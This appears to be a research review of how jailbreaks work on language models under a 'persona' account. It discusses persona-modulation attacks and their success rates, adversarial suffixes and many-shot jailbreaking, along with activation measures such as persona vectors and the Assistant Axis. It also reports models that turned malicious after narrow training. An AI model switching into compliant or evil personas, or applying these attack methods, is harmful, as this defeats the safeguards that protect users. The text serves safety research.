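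Post-training then makes the Assistant the default character but doesn't erase the others, which the model still uses when someone asks for a story or an imitation.

Once the model is in use, the prompt is the only evidence about who speaks next. An ordinary question in the usual chat format is strong evidence for the Assistant. If the prompt is instead a comic play in which a retired vandal has the next line, and the evidence for him is strong enough, the model answers as the vandal. Its behavior should then change on many topics at once, because a character comes with a whole set of traits, such as the vandal's knowledge of saws, his opinions about the police and his complaints about his knees.

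### A mixture of personas

The argument has a compact mathematical form. Let z stand for a persona. The probability of an answer is then a weighted average over all the personas that the model can simulate:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | z, prompt) · p(z | prompt), summed over z

The first factor is how likely a given persona is to produce the answer. The second is the weight that the model gives to that persona after processing the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the weights depend on how well each persona fits the prompt and on how likely it was beforehand:

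p(vandal | prompt) / p(Assistant | prompt) = [p(prompt | vandal) / p(prompt | Assistant)] · [p(vandal) / p(Assistant)]

Suppose there are only two personas, the Assistant and the vandal, and post-training has left them with weights of 0.999 and 0.001. When asked how to cut down a stop sign, the Assistant explains 2% of the time and the vandal 90% of the time. If the question is asked plainly, so that it favors neither persona, the chance of an answer is 0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.90, or about 2%.

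Now someone puts the question into the comic play, whose text is 3,000 times more likely if the next speaker is the vandal than if it is the Assistant. The odds that the vandal speaks next rise from 1:999 to about 3:1, so the chance of an answer becomes 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.90, or 68%. Suppose also that the Assistant would explain how to force a park padlock 5% of the time and the vandal 80% of the time. The play raises the chance of that answer too, even though it doesn't mention padlocks.

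| | Plain chat | Inside the play |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Assistant | 0.999 | 0.25 |
| Weight on the vandal | 0.001 | 0.75 |
| Chance of an answer about the stop sign | 2% | 68% |
| Chance of an answer about the padlock | 5% | 61% |

The overall chance of an answer can also rise without a change of character. If the weights stay at 0.999 and 0.001 but something raises the Assistant's chance of answering to 68%, the overall chance is again 68%. The attack success rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. *R²A* (2026) calls the two factors persona selection, which determines which persona applies, and persona realization, which turns that persona into an answer. A persona switch is a change in selection. These terms describe behavior, and the network need not have a separate part for each.

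Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a similar mixture of one well-behaved and one badly behaved component. They proved that if the bad component has any weight, and its sentences differ enough from those of the good one, then some prompt will bring it out, with a probability that rises with the prompt's length. Under these conditions, training that only makes bad behavior rare would never make a model fully safe. In their experiments on Meta's LLaMA models, such prompts moved the output toward that of the badly behaved component. *PICLe* (2024) used the same kind of mixture to choose the prompt examples that best steer a model toward one desired persona.

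Wolf and colleagues note that one can write any language model as a mixture, for instance by treating each source of its training text as a component, so the formula is not itself evidence for the persona account. Under the persona account, the components also behave like characters. Each should keep its traits across topics, and a successful jailbreak should bring out traits unrelated to refusal. Compliance with many different harmful requests is weaker evidence, because an attack that disabled refusal in general would also produce it.

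### Simulators and role-play

The idea predates ChatGPT. In September 2022, a writer known as janus published *Simulators*, an essay that treats a language model as a simulator and the characters in its output as simulacra. A simulacrum may have goals even if the simulator has none. As Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* explains, janus argued that models like GPT don't fit any of the categories safety researchers had mostly discussed: agents, which pursue goals; genies, which follow orders; and oracles, which answer questions.

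*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops this into a way of describing chatbots without treating them as people. It starts with a base model, which has had only pre-training. To make the model act as a chatbot, a developer begins the conversation with a hidden introduction that describes a helpful assistant and includes sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is then what such an assistant would say. But the introduction is short and the conversation keeps growing, so the user's text can extend or override the original description and, deliberately or by accident, move the model into a different role.

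Shanahan and colleagues prefer to compare a language model to an actor in improvised theater rather than one who studies a part in advance, because the model keeps a range of characters open and narrows it as the dialogue proceeds. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot can play that role without settling on an object, by giving answers consistent with its earlier ones and naming an object that fits them at the end. If the user regenerates that last response, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits the answers.

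On the persona account, a jailbreak switches the model to a different character rather than exposing its true self. A model trained on the full range of human writing can produce unpleasant characters, but on this view they are no more authentic than the polite one. Shanahan and colleagues call this role-play "all the way down". They focus on base models and take no position on whether a network explicitly represents its characters. Their paper therefore provides a vocabulary for the persona account but doesn't establish that a safety-trained model works this way.

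*Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models played their assigned personas less faithfully in longer dialogues and drifted back toward their default behavior. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the persona account, in which each answer in character is further evidence for the character and should establish the persona more firmly. The user's messages might explain some of the drift, since a string of practical tasks is itself evidence for an assistant. Post-training may also keep pulling the model back to the Assistant, beyond setting a starting weight.

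### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues published the fullest statement of the idea on an Anthropic research blog in February 2026, crediting janus, Shanahan and others with its origins. In their version, pre-training gives a model a probability distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about the Assistant, which might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example is then evidence about which hypothesis is right. If an example shows the Assistant giving a careful answer, the hypotheses that predicted a careful answer gain weight. The model still has a distribution over personas after training, and the prompt can shift it further.

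A jailbreak can also work without introducing another named character like the vandal, by shifting weight toward a version of the Assistant that complies. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaking this way. This broader version of the persona account covers more attacks, but it's harder to test because compliance may be the only unusual trait to look for, whereas a retired vandal has many.

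Much of the evidence comes from training that has surprisingly wide effects. Researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code, and it began saying it wanted to harm people. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, stated that the United States had 38 states, as though writing in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of person would produce the training examples. Someone who slips flaws into a customer's code may well be malicious, and someone who uses the old bird names is probably from the nineteenth century. This also explains why the model did not become malicious more broadly when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because supplying what a user asks for is weak evidence of malice.

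These explanations came after the results, and explanations in terms of character can be made to fit different results. Well-meaning beginners write a lot of insecure code, so if the first model had stayed friendly, a defender of the persona account could have said that it had learned to play a beginner. The explanation for the bird names is more convincing, since it is hard to think of another common type of writer who would use them.

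Studies of activations also support the persona account. Researchers examined OpenAI's GPT-4o after training of the first kind and found a feature that strongly controlled the bad behavior. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. *The Assistant Axis* also reports a direction in activations tied to the default persona. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect emotional content in the activations of both base and post-trained models, and presents this as support for the persona selection model. This result suggests that post-training reuses existing concepts, but a model could reuse its concept of anger without reusing an angry character.

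Marks and colleagues warn that the evidence may make their model look stronger than it is, because researchers may recognize concepts inherited from pre-training more easily than new ones. Post-trained models do contain some new features, which made up less than 1% of the total in one study but often concern behaviors such as refusal. This exception may therefore matter more for a theory of jailbreaks than for a theory of assistants in general. If post-training builds some refusal mechanisms from scratch, an attack might disable them without affecting the choice of character.

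Refusal also extends beyond the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document, with no chat format, that listed steps for producing a biological weapon. The model always changed the subject. In another test, the user's message described a coin flip that would decide between a task Claude prefers and a harmful one, and stopped before the result. The model completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

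Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes. If so, switching personas would not remove all protection, because a vandal character written by Claude might share some of Claude's reluctance. They also consider whether the model has aims apart from those of its personas. At one extreme, it has none and runs the Assistant the way a neutral operating system runs a program. At the other, it plays the Assistant only as long as that serves its own aims. In between, it might have learned a simple routing mechanism that chooses personas in pursuit of a goal that no single persona has, such as keeping users engaged.

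Marks and colleagues are confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but unsure whether they explain everything or will remain as important. Longer post-training gives a model more opportunity to learn behavior that no character in the pre-training text had. But Marks and colleagues did not find that the persona selection model became a worse guide during 2025, when developers expanded post-training substantially. Others have started to build on the idea. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to write one well-defined character into the pre-training text, so that post-training only has to attach the Assistant to it.

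### Suffixes and the intoxicated author

Unreadable suffixes are hard to explain on the persona account, because it's not obvious which character a string of stray brackets and broken phrases would suggest. Marks and colleagues doubt that adding one of the suffixes Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 would make a model regard the Assistant as more likely to comply with a request. They grant that these attacks therefore appear to be in tension with their account.

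Marks and colleagues reply that adversarial suffixes exploit bugs in the language model that corrupt its rendition of the Assistant. Attackers optimize these strings to make the response open with agreement. That opening is evidence that the Assistant is complying, so the model continues the response with more compliance. They compare this to changing a character's behavior by intoxicating the story's author, who is still writing the same character but doing it badly.

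In terms of the mixture, the suffix impairs how the model realizes the Assistant but doesn't change which persona it selects. The persona selection model can therefore still stand as a theory of assistants, because Marks and colleagues never claimed that the simulation was perfect or that personas explained all behavior. But the persona account fails as a general theory of jailbreaks. The perturbation account describes strings that should not matter but make the model render the Assistant wrongly, so under this reply it is in effect the account that explains suffixes, at least up to the first words of the answer.

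Personas still matter after an agreeable opening, because the opening is evidence about what the Assistant is doing. Marks and colleagues observe that many other jailbreaks work on the same principle. But Ben-Tov and colleagues' blocking experiments on Gemma2-2B showed that suffixes do something besides produce such an opening.

The reply also rests on a doubt that Marks and colleagues do not report testing. The results of Duan and colleagues and of Zhao, Li and colleagues leave open the possibility that some suffixes carry meaning for a model. If so, the persona account could explain those suffixes without appealing to bugs. Arditi and colleagues' preliminary finding that a model kept its personality after losing its refusal direction fits the intoxicated author better. Different suffixes may well work in different ways.

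A model can also stop writing as the Assistant without taking on another character. When Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 a message that contained only a placeholder from a programming template, it replied with many lines of code, apparently because it treated the whole conversation as part of a script.

If defenders of the persona account attribute every jailbreak with a recognizable character to selection and every other jailbreak to a bug, no jailbreak can count as evidence against the account. They need a sign of selection that doesn't depend on the attack's success, which unrelated traits could provide. A model that has switched personas should also answer harmless questions in the new character's voice, while a model producing a distorted version of the Assistant should show no coherent new personality.

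### Three things that role-play can do

Role-play is the type of jailbreak that best fits the persona account, but people use the term for prompts that work in at least three ways. A prompt can change the character who answers, make a request look legitimate, or present harmful content as fiction.

| Effect | Example | Who answers | Expected effect on a later, unrelated harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
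| Change of character | The model speaks as a retired vandal | The vandal | More likely to comply, if the vandal would |
| Apparent legitimacy | The user claims to be replacing a damaged sign for the town | The Assistant | None, unless the claim also covers the new request |
| Fiction | The user asks for a comic scene about sign thieves | The Assistant, as author | None outside the story |

Only the change of character is a persona switch. A user who claims to work for the town gives the Assistant a reason to help but doesn't replace it with another character. Helping may be the right response if the claim is true, and if it is false, the Assistant has been fooled about the facts, as a human clerk might be. When the request is framed as fiction, the Assistant may agree because a story about a theft usually harms no one. Its error is to overlook that accurate instructions remain accurate when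 a character speaks them. In both cases, the Assistant becomes more likely to answer, but its weight in the mixture stays the same.

Giarrusso and colleagues draw much the same distinctions in their classification of jailbreaks, which lists role play, benign context framing and fictional framing separately. They also note that attackers often combine these techniques. The comic play combines a new character with a fictional setting, so its success would not show which one mattered.

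It can be hard, even in principle, to tell whether a model has taken on a character or is writing fiction. When a model produces a vandal's words, in one sense the vandal is speaking, and in another the Assistant is writing lines for a vandal. Marks and colleagues make a similar distinction for training, between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Both children may say the same words, but only the one who was really bullying will keep doing it after the play. The equivalent check for a jailbreak is whether the model's new behavior continues after the story ends.

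Early experiments on role-play did not separate these effects. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to help write prompts that assigned models characters likely to comply with a given kind of harmful request. They covered 43 categories of harm and collected 1,935 responses from each model under attack. The share of harmful responses rose from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% for Anthropic's Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% for Vicuna. These figures are probably underestimates, because the automated judge missed about a third of the harmful responses in a sample that people had labeled.

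Shah and colleagues note that the best attacks Zou and colleagues developed on Vicuna succeeded 46.9% of the time against GPT-4 but only 2.1% of the time against Claude 2. Claude 2 could thus resist transferred suffixes and still be highly vulnerable to personas. This contrast is suggestive at most, since the two studies used different requests and judges, and the suffixes may have transferred poorly because Claude 2 had less in common with Vicuna.

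Shah and colleagues argued that a persona is more useful to an attacker than a suffix, because the model will then help with one step after another throughout a conversation. The persona account predicts this kind of broad change, but their main experiment didn't test for it, since they chose new characters for each category of harm and scored only the first response. The highest success rates, averaged over the three models, were for promoting xenophobia (96.30%), political disinformation (82.96%) and sexism (80.74%). In these categories the harm lies largely in the opinions that the character voices, so playing the part convincingly is almost the same as complying. Success in them is therefore weaker evidence of whether a persona also gets the model to give dangerous instructions.

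More recent work takes role-play prompts apart. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote four role-play prompts and divided each into a persona, a scenario and a set of instructions. They tested all eight combinations of these parts around the same harmful requests, on models from three families. They also wrote a harmless twin for each request, with the same topic and form. This let them measure how sharply a model's activations distinguished harmful from harmless versions. Let r be the average difference between the two when the requests appear alone, and δ the same difference when they appear inside the role-play. Their score is

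ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A score near 1 means the role-play leaves the distinction at full strength, and a score near 0 means little of it remains. In successful attacks, the distinction stayed strong at the words of the request but weakened at the template tokens where the answer begins. When Chowdhury and colleagues reversed selected changes that the role-play had made to the activations at those template tokens, the models refused again.

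The models evidently still distinguished the harmful request from its harmless twin, which counts against the idea that these prompts work by disguising the request. This fits a character who recognizes the harm and doesn't mind, but it would also fit an Assistant who has accepted an excuse. Suffixes weaken the refusal signal near the same point in the prompt, so that pattern doesn't identify a persona switch either. The tests of separate parts make it harder to attribute a role-play's success to the character alone, because the effect of each part depended on which others were present, and a part that did little alone could matter a great deal in combination.

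## Measuring persona shifts in a model's activations

Compliance alone cannot show that a model's persona has switched, so researchers have looked for signs of the persona in the model's activations. They can measure these signs even when the model is answering harmless questions, before it has complied with a harmful request.

### How researchers extract a persona vector

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the usual method in 2025. Researchers choose a trait, such as evil, and write two sets of instructions, one telling the model to show the trait and the other to do the opposite. They then ask the model the same questions under both sets. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues give the example of someone who has found a neighbor's lost wallet, full of cash. The evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.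 Following Chen and colleagues, they combined 20 questions with five wordings of the instruction to get 100 answers for each persona.

Models don't always follow such instructions, so a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and again for coherence. The researchers discard answers that score too low on either. For each remaining answer, they average the activations over all its tokens at one layer. The persona vector is then

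v = (mean activation on answers with the trait) − (mean activation on answers with its opposite)

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the first tracking the topic and the second the trait. Evil answers about money and gardening give (5, 3) and (1, 4), and harmless answers to the same questions give (5, 1) and (1, 2). The averages are (3, 3.5) and (3, 1.5), so their difference v is (0, 2). The topic cancels out because both sets of answers share it, and *SYNC* (2026) gives this as the reason for averaging the differences. Anything the two sets don't share remains, so if the evil answers are also shorter, v will partly represent length.

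Other researchers have applied the method to many traits. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) extracts a vector for altruism from a small Qwen model, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits.

Researchers check a persona vector in two ways. One is to take the activation h from a new answer and calculate its projection, which is how far it extends in the vector's direction:

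p = ⟨h, v⟩ / ‖v‖

If new evil answers have high projections and harmless ones have low ones, the vector tracks the trait. This shows only a correlation, because the direction might represent that a text is evil without helping to produce it. The other check is to steer the model with v while it answers neutral questions that weren't used to extract v. If the answers turn evil, and random vectors of similar size don't have this effect, then moving the activations along this direction is one cause of evil answers.

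Even successful steering along v doesn't show that a jailbreak works through v. To show that, researchers would have to cancel the movement the jailbreak causes along v and find that the attack then fails.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used steering to test a central assumption of the persona account, that models acquire their characters in pre-training. They studied OLMo-3, an open seven-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. They extracted working vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy from a copy saved after only 0.22% of pre-training, and these vectors still steered the finished assistant, so post-training evidently did not build the traits from scratch. But the directions kept changing during pre-training, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end, where 1 means the same direction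 and 0 means perpendicular.

The name "persona vector" is too broad, since each vector tracks a single trait and a character has many. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that researchers have no precise definition of a persona and use the word interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". A shift in activations along the evil vector could mean that the model has switched to a villain persona, or that it is still the Assistant and is writing an unusually nasty sentence.

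### A map of 275 roles

*The Assistant Axis*, by Lu and colleagues, extends the method from traits to whole characters. They tested three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, on 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive. For each role, they collected 1,200 answers by pairing each of five system prompts with 240 questions. A judge sorted the answers by whether the model played the role fully, played it while still calling itself an AI, or did not play it. They then averaged the activations separately for full and partial role-play, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

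They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Although the models' activation spaces have thousands of dimensions, the first 4 directions covered 70% of the variation among roles in Gemma, as did the first 8 in Qwen and the first 19 in Llama.

The leading component was much the same in all three models. Characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan were at one end, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant were at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultant's end. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from that end, but on the next nine components it was at least 0.27 from either end. The characters therefore differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

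Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis more directly, as

a = (mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean activation of the fully played roles)

In each model's middle layer, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the leading component. A model's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto a, and a lower value means the model is further from the Assistant.

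Steering a model along the axis changes which character it presents itself as. When Qwen's system prompt said it was an economist and a user asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After Lu and colleagues steered it away from the Assistant, it named São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style. When base models were steered toward the Assistant, they more often described themselves as people in supportive or professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants. The axis thus seems to build on human characters that the models had already learned.

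Movement along the axis needs careful interpretation because any push that points partly along the axis will shift the model's position, even if the later layers do nothing with it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) separates this passive effect from an active one for a similar axis. For each later layer, it estimates how far random directions move the activations, given their cosine similarity with the axis, and counts only movement beyond that estimate as active.

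The axis also leaves out much of what a model computes. On 18,777 answers from ordinary chats, all the role components combined explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues caution that some features of the Assistant may not lie along any straight line. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses Chen and colleagues' method to build a persona vector for the Assistant, which has a cosine similarity of 0.831 with the published axis. Some of this similarity is expected, because the contrasting roles came from the far end of that axis. Vectors built in other languages were less similar to the English axis, at 0.725 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.604 for those with little.

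In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that the refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the axis in two smaller models, so position on the axis is not simply a measure of refusal.

### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested their models on 1,100 prompts, each pairing a persona prompt with a harmful question, from Shah and colleagues' jailbreaks. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. These rates don't show whether the persona prompts worked by moving the models along the axis. Steering gives some evidence that position on the axis matters, because moving the models further from the Assistant raised the rate slightly and moving them toward it lowered the rate.

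In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues measured the model's position before it had seen any harmful request. The first turn assigned the model one of the 275 roles and asked one of ten harmless questions, and the second turn asked one of 440 harmful questions. Across the 2,750 first turns, they compared the model's position during its first answer with the share of harmful answers in the second turn. First turns that moved the model further from the Assistant were followed by more harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers (the square of the correlation).

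The first answers were about harmless subjects, so their positions can't merely reflect harmful content. But the role prompt was still in the conversation when the harmful question was asked, so it could have caused both the shift and the harmful answer without the shift contributing to the answer.

The angel and demon roles show why the correlation is only moderate. They lie at similar distances from the Assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. In the mixture of personas, position on the axis roughly tracks how much weight the Assistant has lost, regardless of which character gained it. In the earlier example, the comic play gave the vandal a weight of 0.75, which raised the chance of an answer about the stop sign to 68%. If that weight had gone to an angel who answers 1% of the time, the chance would be 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.01, or about 1%.

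Activations near the Assistant's end very rarely preceded harmful answers, so in role-plays, leaving the Assistant persona looks more like a precondition for harm than a sufficient cause. The experiment didn't test suffix attacks, so it can't show whether the same holds for jailbreaks that assign no role.

### A feature for toxic characters

A measure of persona jailbreaks should ideally show which character the model has moved toward. One candidate is the "toxic persona" feature that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They studied versions of GPT-4o that became broadly malicious after training on insecure code or other narrow sets of bad examples. They used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations down into 2.1 million features, picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, and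 steered the model with each. The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect, making an ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Suppressing it made the badly trained models behave better, so it was a cause of their misbehavior.

They then tested how the feature responded to 15,000 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online and 15,000 ordinary instructions. Another model, o3-mini, labeled a prompt as a persona jailbreak if it described an unusual, rule-breaking character in detail and told the model to adopt that character. Each prompt's score was the feature's highest activity on that prompt.

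Wang and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well these scores separated the groups. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt from the other group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if the persona jailbreaks scored 9, 7 and 4 and the other prompts scored 5, 2 and 1, the persona jailbreak would score higher in eight of the nine pairs, for an AUROC of 0.89.

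The feature scored 0.96 at separating persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions and 0.93 at separating them from other jailbreaks. The second figure is more informative because it shows that the feature does not respond equally to all jailbreaks. Persona jailbreaks therefore differ from other jailbreaks in the model's activations as well as in their wording.

An AUROC does not depend on how common the attacks are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a persona jailbreak, and a threshold catches 90% of these while flagging 5% of other prompts. Fewer than one in 50 flagged prompts would then be a persona jailbreak.

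The result also doesn't show that the model adopted the character. The scores come from the prompts, and the feature might activate simply because the model is reading vicious text in a character's description. A stricter comparison would use harmless prompts about equally unpleasant characters, such as a request to summarize a novel with a cruel narrator. Wang and colleagues did not report which jailbreaks succeeded, and their steering experiments concerned misbehavior after training, so these results don't show that suppressing the feature would make a persona jailbreak fail.

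*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer by looking at the answers. It studies models that researchers had trained to be evil, either always or only when a trigger appeared. Successful persona jailbreaks produced answers with high projections on an evil persona vector, while failed direct requests stayed near the baseline. But the two groups differed both in whether the prompt included a persona and in whether the answer was harmful. Comparing successful and failed attempts with the same persona prompt would show more clearly whether the shift predicts success.

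### Do characters have basins?

Some descriptions of persona switches suggest that a model can get stuck in a character, as if each character had its own basin. In the mathematics of changing systems, a basin is a set of states from which a system settles toward the same end point. The system returns after a small push, but if it is pushed past the basin's edge, it settles somewhere else and stays there after the push ends. If characters have basins, a jailbreak might need to work only once, and the model would remain in the new character through later, innocent messages.

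Lu and colleagues tracked the models' positions on the axis in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the Assistant when helping with coding or writing, but moved away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though nobody was trying to jailbreak them. In its account of the work, Anthropic calls the models only loosely tethered to the Assistant.

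To find out what caused the shifts, the researchers converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. They then used linear regression on these to predict the model's position in its next answer. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R²), but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had changed since the previous answer.

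A simple model shows why this suggests little inertia. Let s be the model's position after a turn, and let g be the position toward which the latest message pulls it:

new s = λ · (old s) + (1 − λ) · g

Here λ is the share of the old position that carries over. If λ is 0, the latest message determines the model's position, so it predicts the position very well. It predicts the change less well, because the change also depends on the previous position. If λ is close to 1, the position reflects many past messages, and the latest one mainly explains the latest small change. Lu and colleagues found that position was much easier to predict than change, which is the pattern for a low λ.

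But this evidence is weaker than it looks because messages in the same conversation resemble one another. The table shows what the simple model predicts in four invented cases. Random variation is measured in units of the variance of g and does not carry over between turns.

| λ | Correlation between successive values of g | Random variation | Position explained | Change explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
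| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 19% | 95% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 64% | 7% |

The last two cases both come close to the published figures, although one has no inertia and the other has a lot. When successive messages are similar, a regression cannot easily separate the effect of the latest message from the effects of earlier ones. Lu and colleagues also warn that each user message depends on the conversation so far. A model that has drifted into mysticism will tend to receive mystical replies, and the regression attributes their effect to the latest message.

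One of their case studies is just as ambiguous. In it, the user jailbroke Qwen by telling it to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. The model moved far from the Assistant and gave unethical information. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while requests for practical explanations gradually brought it back into the Assistant's normal range. When the user then asked for help with a fake passport, the model refused in half of the repeated runs and complied in the other half, so a normal position on the axis did not fully restore its safety. Lu and colleagues take the return as a sign of an "Assistant attractor", but the requests for explanations might have drawn Assistant-like answers whatever the model's previous state.

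Other studies find that history does matter. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave three open models series of related questions and measured whether behaviors persisted from one answer to the next. They added the probability that a behavior present in one answer appeared again in the next to the probability that an absent behavior stayed absent. The sum would be 1 if the previous answer made no difference. It averaged 1.31 and was highest for refusal, at 1.57 and 1.59 on two sets of questions. On one of these sets, a model refused 90% of the time if it had just refused, but only 33% of the time if it had just complied.

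The order of the questions may explain part of this persistence. Simhi and colleagues grouped similar questions together, so a request that deserved refusal was probably often followed by another. The effect weakened when they shuffled the topics, which could mean either that the habit depends on a coherent conversation or that the grouping created much of the apparent habit.

Ko and Geiping (2026) use the word "basin" in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They had copies of the same model debate each other for up to 20 turns and found that each model's conversations ended in a recognizable region of its own. The pattern held when they repeated selected debates or removed the opposing roles. But they located these regions using embeddings of the text, not activations. The regions also distinguish one model from another, not the characters a single model can play. Different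 partners drew the models toward their own styles, to varying degrees. The study supports the idea that models have conversational habits, but does not test whether a jailbroken model stays in character.

### An experiment that would show a basin

Researchers could directly test whether the latest message or the earlier conversation determines a model's position. They could lead one copy of the model into a character and keep another as the Assistant, in conversations of similar length and subject. They would then send both copies the same series of harmless messages, written in advance so that a drifting model could not influence what it was asked. If the two copies' positions converged almost at once, the latest message would determine the position. If they stayed apart for many turns, the earlier conversation would have a lasting effect.

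The opening role prompt complicates this test. A language model's only memory of earlier turns is the conversation it processes, so an instruction to play a villain keeps affecting its replies as long as the instruction remains in the conversation. The researchers would have to delete the instruction once the model was in character, leaving only the model's replies. They could also steer the model away from the Assistant for one turn and then stop. If the model stayed in character, neither a standing instruction nor continued steering could explain it.

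Persistence alone wouldn't establish a basin, which must also have an edge. Researchers could vary the strength of the push and look for a threshold below which the model returns to the Assistant and above which it stays away. They could also move the requests gradually from ordinary tasks toward role-play and back, looking for hysteresis, in which the outcome over some range depends on the direction of approach. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes this pattern in a mathematical model where AI adoption can settle at a low or a high level. As one parameter rises, adoption jumps at a certain value, but when the parameter falls again, adoption stays high until a lower value.

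Researchers could score hysteresis in a language model as the area between the outward and return paths. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) applies this score to the simulated mood of an AI agent. The area was zero without a stored mood and rose from 4.36 to 21.19 as the mood's inertia increased. Because the researchers had added the stored mood, the result shows that the score can detect inertia but doesn't show that ordinary models have it.

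The experiment would also need to distinguish a basin from accumulated evidence. In the mixture of personas, every in-character reply raises the odds of that character, and every ordinary exchange lowers them. A model that had played a villain for 20 turns should then need more ordinary messages to return to the Assistant than one that had played him for two. If the villain had a basin, the number of messages needed should depend much less on how long the model had played him.

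## Many-shot jailbreaking as accumulated evidence

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with an invented conversation in which an assistant repeatedly answers requests it should refuse. The attacker's real request comes last. In the stop sign example, the conversation might contain a hundred questions about petty vandalism, each with a cheerful, practical answer.

The perturbation account explains part of this. The model refuses the final question when it is asked alone, and the right response is the same when the earlier text is added. But the added text can run to tens of thousands of tokens, far beyond any usual limit on a small change, and all of it is readable. A person who read the whole conversation would also know what the next line was supposed to be, so the model's answer is not simply an error caused by noise.

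The persona account has a different difficulty because the prompt contains no named role or description of a personality. The speaker is still labeled the assistant, so any new character would have to be the more compliant version of the Assistant that Marks and colleagues propose.

In-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, is a simpler explanation that doesn't require a character. For instance, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next word. It might continue a pattern of compliance in the same way.

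An advantage of many-shot jailbreaking is that researchers can add examples one at a time and measure how the model's behavior changes. This allows a much stricter test of a theory than a single success or failure.

### A power law in the number of examples

The attack became practical during 2023, as developers lengthened the prompts their models could accept. Anil, Durmus and colleagues found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) that it did not work at all on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. They also asked five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits. About 128 examples were enough to make all five give the malign answers.

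The growth was regular. Let P be the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after n examples. On average,

−log P = C · n^(−s) + K

where C, s and K are constants fitted to the data. When K is 0, this relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. C sets the line's height, which Anil and colleagues call the intercept, and s sets its slope. Suppose that C is 8 and s is 0.5. After one example, −log P is 8, so the probability is about 0.03%. Every fourfold increase in examples halves −log P, which takes the probability to 1.8% after 4 examples, 37% after 64 and 61% after 256.

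If defensive training raised the intercept by doubling C to 16, an attacker would need four times as many examples to reach any given probability, but would still reach it. If training instead lowered the slope s to 0.1, the probability would be only about 1% after 256 examples.

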